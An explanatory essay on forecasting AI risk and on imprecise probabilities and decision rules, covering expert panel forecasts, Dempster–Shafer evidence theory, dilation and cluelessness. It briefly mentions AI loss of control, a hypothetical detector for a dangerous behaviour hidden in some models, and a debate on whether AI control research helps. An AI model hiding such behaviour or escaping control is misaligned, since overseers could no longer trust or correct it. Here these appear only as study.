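The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 with 339 experts, tracks how expert opinion changes as evidence arrives. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%, according to the panel's founding paper by Murphy and colleagues.

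Todd reports that two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI had solved another Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers had answered a similar question, and their median estimate for such an achievement was about 2054. The panel's estimates were much closer, but most members still expected it to take longer.

The proof does not show that 60% was a bad forecast, because events with a 60% chance should happen more often than not. It favours someone who gave 81% over someone who gave 30% by a ratio of 2.7, which is modest evidence about who understands AI better. The 10% forecast for 2027 looks worse, though many people who gave low figures were allowing for the delay before any award.

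The panel members' written reasons are more revealing than their numbers. Some of the low forecasters thought that AI would need an entirely new architecture before it could help with problems like these, or that it could apply known techniques but not produce deep new ideas. One expert wrote that the current generation of AI did not seem able to do creative mathematical work "at all". The results of 2026 count heavily against these beliefs, and anyone who rejected the possibility of loss of control on the same grounds has lost that reason. The results are much weaker evidence about whether people can control AI, because a computer can check every step of a proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check what a model will do once people rely on it.

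The panel's views have shifted modestly. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 in spring 2026, 53% of experts thought "technology of the century" was the most likely description, up from 38%. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% down. Some of the panel's short-term forecasts soon became dated. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

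The panel's tenth wave, from June and July 2026, covered benefits, so it cannot show whether opinion on risk has changed again. It does show how much the experts think depends on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected Americans born in 2100 to live to 85 if progress is slow and to 95 if it is rapid. In the previous wave, the experts judged catastrophe five times as likely if progress is rapid. All of these surveys came before the autumn's mathematical results.

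Those results changed some people's minds at once. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, with the same results public, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Deciding between these forecasts requires knowing how well success in mathematics predicts success in work whose results computers cannot check, and the proofs are no evidence about that.

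## Can a degree of belief be a range instead of a number?

Two people may both put the chance of losing control of AI at 0.25, though one has weighed a lot of evidence on both sides and the other has almost none and gave a number only because someone asked for one. Many philosophers and statisticians think the second person should give a range, or report the evidence for the claim separately from the evidence against it. Others think one number is enough if people also say how easily new evidence would change it.

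### Two coins and an urn

Suppose there are two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other could have any bias, and nobody has ever tossed it. The usual credence in heads is 0.5 for both, though for the untested coin this reflects only the lack of a reason to favour either side, rather than evidence from tosses. Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight, and pointed out that weight can grow while the probability stays the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher James Joyce argues that a single number shows which outcome the evidence favours but not how much evidence there is.

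The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this difference can affect people's choices. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays the same prize.

| Bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

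Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they simply want the better chance of winning, the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow adds the same chance to both bets. No single assignment of probabilities can then explain both preferences.

Some experiments suggest that fewer people have these preferences than researchers once thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the preferences differently, arguing that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having an advantage. Someone who fears the urn is rigged can avoid betting on the unknown colours while still using ordinary probabilities.

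### A committee of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities instead of one. A person's credal set contains every assignment of probabilities that they have not ruled out. One can picture it as a committee whose members each hold exact opinions. The lower probability of a claim *X* is the lowest that any member of the set *C* gives it, and the upper probability is the highest:

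$$\underline{P}(X) = \inf_{p \in C} p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \sup_{p \in C} p(X)$$

The lower and upper probabilities of heads are both about 0.5 for the tested coin, but 0 and 1 for the untested one. When new evidence arrives, the person updates each probability function in the set by Bayes' rule, and the results form the new set.

Suppose a legislator in the running example cannot settle on 0.40 for gradual change and allows anything from 0.25 to 0.55. The catch-all stays at 0.15, and the two kinds of fast change share the rest in the same 2 to 1 proportion as before. The chance that the five-year AI law arrives in time then ranges from 0.48 to 0.66, so the committee disagrees about whether the law is more likely to succeed or fail. After a famous theorem is proved early, with the same likelihoods as before and 0.3 for the catch-all, the probability of gradual change ranges from 0.07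 to 0.22 and the law's chance from 0.36 to 0.47. Every member now thinks the law will probably come too late, though they still disagree about the figure.

A list of ranges leaves out some of what the committee believes. Members' probabilities for fast change range from 0.30 to 0.60 before the proof, but no member gives 0.55 to gradual change and 0.60 to fast change, since these add up to more than 1. Calculations therefore have to use each member's probabilities rather than the ranges.

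Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of credal sets, argued that someone with a perfectly clear mind might still refuse to give an exact probability, because any exact figure would be arbitrary given the evidence. The mathematician I. J. Good is usually read as holding that people have exact probabilities but cannot observe them well enough to state them. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed the mathematics and popularized the term "imprecise probabilities".

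Credal sets can also represent a group that disagrees. Suppose two experts agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their opinions gives each event a probability of 1/2 and gives 5/18 to both happening together, but independence would require 1/4. The average therefore implies that the events are dependent, which both experts deny. Keeping both opinions in a set avoids this.

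Ranges also arise when people know the probability of each of two events but not how the events are related. If rapid progress has a probability of 0.6 and a failure to regulate has a probability of 0.7, the probability that both happen could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Multiplying the two probabilities to get 0.42 assumes that the events are independent.

### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, keeps the case for a claim separate from the case against it. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed its central rule by generalising an older statistical method. Glenn Shafer built on Dempster's work in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976).

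*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Andrew Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies the theory to AI. Lohn imagines a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one of the six faces definitely has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because two faces definitely do not. Someone who must give a probability might go by the visible faces and answer 1/3.

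$$\text{Plausibility}(X) = 1 - \text{Belief}(\text{not } X)$$

For the die, Belief and Plausibility are also the lower and upper probabilities, because the true chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if no hidden face has one and 4/6 if they all do. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail after someone combines conflicting evidence.

Lohn represents an opinion about catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (Belief), certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance. A forecaster who puts the probability at 25% might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance and a Plausibility of 0.25, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence in either direction and a Plausibility of 0.997. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters could therefore have the same Belief, although their probabilities differ by a factor of about 250.

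These examples depend on Lohn's formula for converting triplets into probabilities, which divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. The formula gives [0.001, 0, 0.999] a probability of 1, although there is almost no evidence. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 0.499 instead of 0.25, so the triplets are clearer than the probabilities derived from them.

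Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Answers to the second question may be no more accurate, since people have less practice at giving them, but Lohn's main aim is to make discussions of risk clearer.

### Combining two experts

Suppose Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder committed by one person. Her accusation supports a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but gives no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, then accuses Professor Plum.

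Peacock and Scarlett cannot both be reliable, so Dempster's rule discards that case, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The remaining cases are that only Peacock is reliable (0.20), only Scarlett is (0.15) or neither is (0.05). Dividing each by their total of 0.40 gives a Belief of 0.50 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left as ignorance. Yager's rule adds the conflicting 0.6 to ignorance instead of discarding it.

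Lohn applies these rules to two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The results depend heavily on what the experts think about the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
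| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume the experts have independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same evidence and judged it differently. It resembles an average, so agreement between the experts does not count as extra evidence.

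The result of 0.04 is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule treats both estimates as separate evidence against catastrophe. This is right if each expert started from even odds and the evidence lowered their estimate. But suppose both started from a prior of 0.10, and independent evidence raised one estimate to 0.15 and the other to 0.20. Applying both likelihood ratios to that prior gives a combined probability of 0.28. Anyone who combines experts' estimates therefore needs to know their priors.

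### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to Dempster's rule in 1984 with a medical example. One doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Another gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Both doctors consider a tumour very unlikely, but it is the only diagnosis they both allow, so the rule discards the others and gives a tumour a Belief of 1.

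According to *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for evidence theory, Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the doctors' opinions, not in the rule. In the guide's model, each doctor has considered only two diseases, and the patient has a disease that at least one of them named. The Belief that the patient has either meningitis or concussion is then 0.98, and the Plausibility of a tumour is 0.02.

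Another solution is to allow for the possibility that a doctor is wrong. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) develops a general way to do this. If we treat each doctor as 90% reliable and assign the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01. Even with 99.9% reliability, the tumour gets only 0.06.

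Zadeh's result therefore depends on treating two people who contradict each other as infallible. Bayes' rule has the same weakness when someone gives a diagnosis a probability of zero. Someone combining the views of opposed AI experts should not treat either as completely reliable, or an outcome that both consider unlikely could look certain.

### When learning widens the range

A well-known objection to credal sets is dilation, in which learning the answer to a question makes a credence less precise, whatever the answer is. The philosopher Roger White made it prominent in 2010 with an example that Eva and Stern also use in *Comparative Opinion Loss*. One coin has heads and tails and is known to be fair. Another has a black side and a grey side, and its bias is completely unknown.

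Somebody tosses both coins out of sight and announces either "match", meaning heads with black or tails with grey, or "split", meaning heads with grey or tails with black. Suppose that a committee member gives black a probability of *b* and treats the tosses as independent. After hearing "match", that member's credence in heads is

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5\,b}{0.5\,b + 0.5\,(1-b)} = b$$

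After hearing "split", a member's credence in heads is 1 − *b*. The members' values of *b* run from 0 to 1, so whichever announcement they hear, the credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to that whole interval.

White considers this absurd. The announcement links the fair coin to one nobody knows anything about, so it seems to provide no information about heads. The person also knows in advance that their credence will become the whole interval. If people should adopt a credence they know they will have after learning more, this person should adopt the whole interval now, which would mean ignoring the evidence that the coin is fair.

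Joyce accepts that the range widens but denies that the announcement is irrelevant. "Match" is strong evidence for heads if the second coin almost always lands black, and for tails if it almost always lands grey. Someone who doesn't know the bias therefore knows that the announcement matters but not in which direction. The two announcements also leave the person with different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same. If they later learned that black has a probability of 0.9, their credence in heads would become 0.9 after "match" and 0.1 after "split".

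A similar case could arise in AI safety. Suppose researchers have hidden a dangerous behaviour in exactly half of a batch of models, and a new detector flags one of them. If the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of model but its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, the credence that this model is dangerous widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If the detector is known to be right at least 60% of the time, the range is 0.6 to 1 after a flag and 0 to 0.4 after an all-clear. The range is wide because people don't know how accurate the detector is, and testing the detector would narrow it.

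Pedersen and Wheeler show in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation requires a credal set that allows the claim and the new information to be related. They argue that dilation is reasonable when the relationship is unknown. For example, if a fair coin is tossed twice and the first outcome could affect the second, learning the second outcome should widen the credence about the first.

In White's example, they think a person can consistently treat the announcement as irrelevant to heads, while treating heads as relevant to the announcement. Irrelevance works in both directions for exact probabilities, but not always for sets. However, this requires different sets for the two questions. If a committee member keeps heads at 0.5 after either announcement, and *m* is the probability of a match, then

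$$P(\text{black}) = 0.5\,m + 0.5\,(1-m) = 0.5$$

No such member can represent ignorance about the second coin. Pedersen and Wheeler offer their model mainly to show that credal sets can accommodate both intuitions, and they do not insist that it is the correct one.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways to avoid the widening, either by changing the rule for updating or by allowing only credal sets in which dilation cannot occur. Both have drawbacks. Henry Kyburg's theory takes the first approach and always uses the most precise estimate available, which departs from Bayes' rule. Restricting the sets would rule out the case that motivated them, in which someone is certain that one coin is fair and completely ignorant about the other.

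Giving up numbers does not avoid dilation either. Eva and Stern consider someone who only compares how likely claims are, and who finds heads and tails equally likely but cannot compare black with grey. After hearing "match", this person knows that heads is true exactly when black is, and tails exactly when grey is. They must then either lose the comparison between heads and tails or gain one between black and grey. Similar losses of opinion follow from weak principles about comparing claims, so dilation is not limited to credal sets.

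### When a range never narrows

Complete ignorance creates a different problem. Suppose that someone's credal set includes every prior from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis. If evidence has a likelihood ratio of *L* in favour of the hypothesis, a member with prior *x* moves to

$$\frac{Lx}{1 - x + Lx}$$

A prior of 0 stays at 0, a prior of 1 stays at 1, and the priors between them still cover every value in between. The range is therefore 0 to 1 however strong the evidence is, provided both hypotheses allow it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Excluding only 0 and 1 does not help, because some members still have priors as close to 0 as one likes. The range has to stop at some distance from both ends:

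| Starting range | After a likelihood ratio of 3 | After a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.03 to 0.997 | 0.91 to 0.99999 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.96 | 0.991 to 0.9999 |

A weaker form of the problem affects anyone who starts with a wide range and has only weak evidence, as people often do with AI. For example, a likelihood ratio of 3 narrows a range of 0.1 to 0.9 only slightly.

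Susanna Rinard concludes that a credence covering the whole interval is never legitimate. Walley regarded inertia as the natural result of having no prior opinion, and noted that near-complete ignorance can still lead to useful conclusions. Suppose each committee member treats a coin as if they had already seen two tosses, but the members disagree about how many were heads, and fractional counts are allowed. Their credences in heads on the next toss initially cover everything between 0 and 1. After 90 heads in 100 real tosses, they lie between 90/102 and 92/102, or about 0.88 and 0.90. The range narrows because no member is stubborn. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

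With twenty imaginary tosses instead of two, the final range would be 0.75 to 0.92. Someone who turned to credal sets to avoid arbitrary numbers therefore still has to choose one, though the choice matters less as evidence accumulates.

Another proposal is to remove members who predicted the evidence badly. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.6 if a hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the committee drops anyone who gave the evidence less than half the probability that the best predictor did. Only members with a prior of at least 0.25 remain, and after updating, their credences range from 0.5 to 1. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary too, and nobody has fully worked out such a rule. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) proposes conditions on the set as a whole, instead of on each member, to deal with inertia and the conflict that dilation creates between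 present and future credences.

These restrictions weaken one common reason for using credal sets. If a set must contain every prior that the evidence allows, it is widest when there is little evidence, which is also when inertia is most likely. Avoiding inertia requires leaving out some priors that the evidence has not excluded.

### One number and how easily it moves

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find this answer silly. The friend could defend it with the usual arguments for exact credences, such as that dropping digits throws away information or that refusing to guess them is giving up, but Clifton thinks few people would be persuaded. If these arguments fail for the eighth digit, they cannot show that credences must always be exact, and the remaining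 question is how imprecise a given credence should be.

One reader replied to Clifton that exact credences are an ideal for perfect reasoners, and that people should approximate this ideal as well as they can. Another wrote that 0.5 is just as exact as 0.50496847, and that the long number sounds silly because it suggests the forecast would hardly change with new information.

That reply points to the main alternative to credal sets, which is to keep one exact credence and record its resilience, or how little new evidence would change it. Carr (2019) is among the philosophers who defend exact credences. Someone who considers every bias of an untested coin equally likely gives heads a credence of 0.5, and one toss that lands heads raises it to 0.67. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the credence is also 0.5, but it is more resilient because it rests on more evidence, and one more head raises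 it only to 0.505.

Resilience may reflect the amount of evidence better than a range does. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a person with a wide range despite plenty of evidence. Someone can also assign a probability of exactly 0.5 because of a symmetry rather than a long record.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin combined the two ideas by rating the reliability of each probability in a set. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, they imagined someone assessing three tennis matches. This person knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better, but not which one. The person might give the player who serves first a 0.5 chance of winning in all three matches. But 0.5 is clearly the most reliable figure only in the first match.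 In the third, figures near 0 and 1 are more reliable than 0.5.

A person with exact credences can represent the same differences by saying how much the result of the first set would change their forecast. The forecast would change little if the players are evenly matched and a lot if one is much better.

But resilience does not justify preferring a bet on red to a bet on blue in Ellsberg's urn. If both colors have a credence of 1/3, the two bets have the same expected value, however much the credence in blue might change later. Defenders of credal sets consider this a serious gap. It matters less to someone who thinks the preference is a mistake or comes from fear of a rigged urn.

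Exact credences are also easier to score. Tournaments can reward honesty by using a scoring rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule giving a single numerical score can reward honesty in this way for imprecise credences. Ranges also have exact endpoints, and someone who cannot justify 0.25 may find it no easier to justify 0.10 and 0.40. Supporters of ranges reply that any model of belief has to use exact values at some point, and that a range is worth the extra complexity when a single number would leave out something important.

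Clifton's example alone doesn't show that people need wide ranges, because few decisions would depend on the difference between 0.50496847 and 0.5. A range of 0.05 to 0.60 for loss of control could change what a government does, so it needs its own justification, such as evidence that fits very different priors. The problem of how to act when committee members recommend different policies also remains.

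A forecaster can often convey much of the information in a range by giving one number and a few conditional ones, as participants in the AI risk debate did when they looked for cruxes. Forecasters have a better reason to give a range when they can't say how any observation would change their credence.

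## How can one choose when probabilities are ranges?

A government that puts the chance of losing control of AI anywhere from 0.05 to 0.60 still has to adopt some policy. If it had a single probability, it could choose the policy with the highest expected value. With a range, one policy may have the highest expected value at the low end and another at the high end, so the government needs a further rule. Some rules that decision theorists have proposed permit nearly every option. Others pick a single option but lead to odd choices in other cases.

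### Three policies in three futures

Suppose a government can wait, build the capacity to respond (inspectors, staff who can test AI systems, emergency powers), or impose strict limits on AI development now. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Gradual change | Fast change, humans in control | Fast change, control lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 95 | 65 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 80 | 75 | 40 |
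| Strict limits now | 50 | 45 | 70 |

Waiting has no downside if change is gradual, but it gives no protection if people lose control of AI. Strict limits give the most protection in that case, but they sacrifice many of AI's benefits in the other two.

Let *q* be the probability that people lose control. The other two futures share the rest in the proportion 4 to 3, as in the running example. The expected score of building capacity is then

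$$(1-q)\left(\tfrac{4}{7} \times 80 + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 75\right) + 40q \approx 77.9 - 37.9q$$

The same calculation for the other policies gives these expected scores:

| Policy | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 78.0 | 61.6 | 32.9 |
| Build capacity | 76.0 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| Strict limits now | 49.0 | 53.4 | 61.1 |

Waiting is best when *q* is below about 0.10, building capacity is best between that and 0.50, and strict limits are best above 0.50. Two advisers who put *q* at 0.15 and 0.45 should therefore recommend the same policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three.

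The table has no column for the catch-all hypothesis, because nobody can score a policy in a future that nobody has described. That omission could change the answer. With the running example's original credences (0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 for the listed futures, and 0.15 for the catch-all), building capacity leads waiting by 3 points across those three futures. Waiting would overtake building capacity if it scored more than 20 points higher in the unlisted futures.

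### Rules for a committee that disagrees

If the government's credal set is a committee, its members' values of *q* run from 0.05 to 0.60. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for turning their opinions into a choice. Three of them matter most here:

- **E-admissibility** permits an option if at least one member gives it the highest expected score, ties included.
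- **Maximality** permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected score according to every member.
- **Maximin expected utility** looks at the lowest expected score that any member gives each option, and picks the option for which this is highest.

All three policies are E-admissible, since each is best for some *q* in the range. They are also all maximal, because no rival can beat a policy at every *q* if that policy is best at one of them. Both rules therefore allow the government to choose any of the three. If evidence narrowed the range to between 0.15 and 0.45, both would permit only building capacity.

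Maximin expected utility selects one option, building capacity, because its lowest expected score is about 55, compared with 49 for strict limits and 33 for waiting. But the choice depends on the ends of the probability range, which are often its least well-supported numbers. If the top of the range rose from 0.60 to 0.80, the lowest expected score for building capacity would fall to about 48, and the rule would select strict limits instead. Troffaes notes that the rule usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, whereas E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options as beliefs become more definite.

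The rules give different answers when the government has a safe but mediocre option. Suppose a compensation fund scores 57 in every future. The fund is not E-admissible, because for every *q* some other policy has an expected score of at least 58.9. But it is maximal, because no single policy beats it across the whole range. Building capacity has an expected score below 57 when *q* is above 0.55, and strict limits do when *q* is below 0.41. Maximin expected utility would choose the fund, because its lowest expected score is 57 and no other policy's is above 55. Troffaes gives a similar example with bets on a coin, in which maximin expected utility selects a bet that is not the best under any probability in the range.

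### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that no rule of this kind is acceptable, and that perfectly rational people therefore have exact credences. He imagined someone whose credence in rain tomorrow runs from 0.10 to 0.80. This person cares only about money, and knows in advance that two bets will come one straight after the other:

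| Bet | If it rains | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with an exact credence will accept at least one, because A has a positive expected value when the chance of rain is below 0.6 and B does when it is above 0.4. For the person with a range, the expected value of A lies between −$5 and $12.50, and that of B between −$7.50 and $10. Permissive rules such as maximality therefore allow them to refuse A, then refuse B, and gain nothing. Elga considers this plainly irrational, since they could foresee the sure gain.

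A government could make the same mistake with two programmes. One is beneficial if AI changes society quickly and the other if it does so slowly, and running both brings a gain either way. But officials who judge each programme on its own could reject both as too uncertain.

Elga examined several ways to rule out the double refusal. One is to bet as if the midpoint of the range were an exact credence. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the person, which is as arbitrary as the exact credence they had declined to give. Another is to say that acting narrows the range, so that refusing A raises the lowest credence in rain to 0.60. But then someone who puts on a rain poncho would become confident of rain, although their choice of clothing is no evidence about the weather.

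A third proposal is that someone who refuses A should plan to accept B, and keep to the plan. Elga replies that B has the same consequences for someone who refused A as for someone who never heard of A, so if the latter may refuse B, the former may too. Defenders of planning answer that people who keep to their plans sometimes end up better off. But they have to accept that a past decision can bind someone who would lose nothing by breaking it.

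Elga (2012) acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin expected utility survives the argument. A person who follows the rule and thinks ahead sees that after accepting A they would also accept B, because a certain $5 is better than a worst case of −$5. After refusing A they would refuse B as well and end with nothing, so they accept both.

A drawback of this rule is that it sometimes makes people pay to avoid information. In the dilation example with two coins, an announcement widens the credence that the fair coin landed heads from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the fair coin lands heads. Before the announcement, its expected profit is $1. Afterwards, its lowest expected profit is a loss of $4, so a person following the rule refuses it. If they knew this in advance, they would pay almost $1 to make the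 choice before the announcement. According to *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019), maximality permits such behaviour in some cases but does not require it.

Others accept that a person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi did so openly, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices without them. By the time B is offered, the person has already refused A, so the sure gain is no longer available. Defenders of this reply still have to explain why someone who knew about both bets from the start isn't at fault for ending up $5 worse off than they could have been.

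The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if using ranges leads to bad choices, this would not show that ranges describe belief badly. People who cannot rank two goods can also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. For example, someone unable to compare a career in music with one in law could swap music for law, and then law for a worse-paid job in music. Few people would conclude from this that every pair of careers must be exactly comparable. Even if this defence succeeds, a person whose beliefs are ranges still needs a rule for choosing.

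### Clueless about the long run

Permissive rules cause more trouble when a choice has large long-run effects that are hard to predict. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people who judge actions by all their consequences have almost no idea which actions are best, because the consequences continue for centuries. Mogensen illustrates this with a story that Johann Kühberger, who later became a priest, saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

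Some of this ignorance is harmless. Leaving home a minute later may change which children strangers conceive, but there is no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great scientist, so the possibilities balance. Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that other cases, which philosophers call complex cluelessness, can't be treated this way. For example, saving children from malaria may raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer babies, and a larger population may strain the environment or speed up invention. There are real reasons on each side and no evident way to weigh them, and Greaves suggested that using ranges of probabilities may be the rational response.

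Mogensen combined that suggestion with the maximality rule. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. On the estimates he cites, and counting only near-term effects, spending that sum on nets does as much good as saving two to ten young children.

The long-run effects could be far larger. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This implies that the future is worth at least 10¹⁶ lives. Let Δ be the amount by which spending $7,500 on nets instead of a wish raises the risk of extinction. Even at ten lives saved, the nets come out worse if

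$$\Delta \times 10^{16} > 10, \quad \text{that is, if } \Delta > 10^{-15}$$

No one seems to have good enough evidence to rule out a change that small in either direction. If even one member of the committee believes in such an increase, maximality no longer requires someone who wants to do the most good to prefer the nets, though it doesn't favour the wish either. Switching to E-admissibility wouldn't help, because the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

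Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous for anything narrower. He also does not claim that maximality is certainly right. He concludes that no convincing theory of choice gives serious weight to both the long run and the depth of our ignorance while still supporting the priorities that effective altruists usually recommend. He raises the same doubt about efforts to prevent extinction, including extinction caused by AI, because there is little good evidence that they work.

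### Unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni has extended the argument to possibilities that people understand only vaguely or have never thought of, a condition he calls unawareness. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets it out in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone's good, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
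2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds.
3. Their understanding of any two actions' total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that concern for the good of everyone, however far away in time or place, never justifies choosing one action over another. DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, since honesty and compassion, for example, can still guide people.

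Probabilities are ranges largely because of the catch-all, the possibilities nobody has thought of. Each newly discovered danger is a reason to revise the estimate of what else has been missed, but nobody knows by how much, so there is little basis for assuming that the unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out. The possibilities people do think of are also a skewed sample, since a wish to act may bring to mind those that favour intervention.

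DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if their aims differ from their makers'. He supposes that such work could lower the chance that AI permanently displaces humans by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1, because safeguards might make companies complacent. The work might also increase some other danger, such as a war between great powers, and it isn't obvious how much better a future under human control would be. He calls the figures guesses, and his point is that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

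Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the long-run future, favor narrower ranges. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one that implies efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. No rule of choice can settle this dispute, because it is about which probabilities belong in the set.

The third premise is much less plausible for goals of limited scope. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their comparisons of actions when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A government that scores policies by what happens to its citizens over the next thirty years can ignore distant galaxies and most of the far future. It still has no record of success with transformative AI and no deep understanding of how AI will change society, so its ranges may be wide.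 But they need not be so wide that no two policies can be compared.

### Making the rules less permissive

In 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held a competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, and the entries did not significantly change their minds. Two of the winning essays propose ways to exclude options that maximality would allow.

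One essay, which readers discuss in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, objects to choosing options that no committee member ranks first, such as the compensation fund. A fair coin toss between building capacity and strict limits has an expected score of at least 58.1 for every *q* from 0.05 to 0.60, so every member prefers it to the fund, which scores 57. The essay concludes that people should choose an option that at least one member considers uniquely best.

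Clifton doubts that this settles much. However the coin lands, some members will again prefer the fund to the policy the coin selected. One member may also think an option is the best while another thinks it is terrible, as with waiting here. Finding the options to exclude is also hard in practice. The essay's author proposed checking whether a $5 donation could be better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, but conceded in the discussion that failing this test does not rule the donation out.

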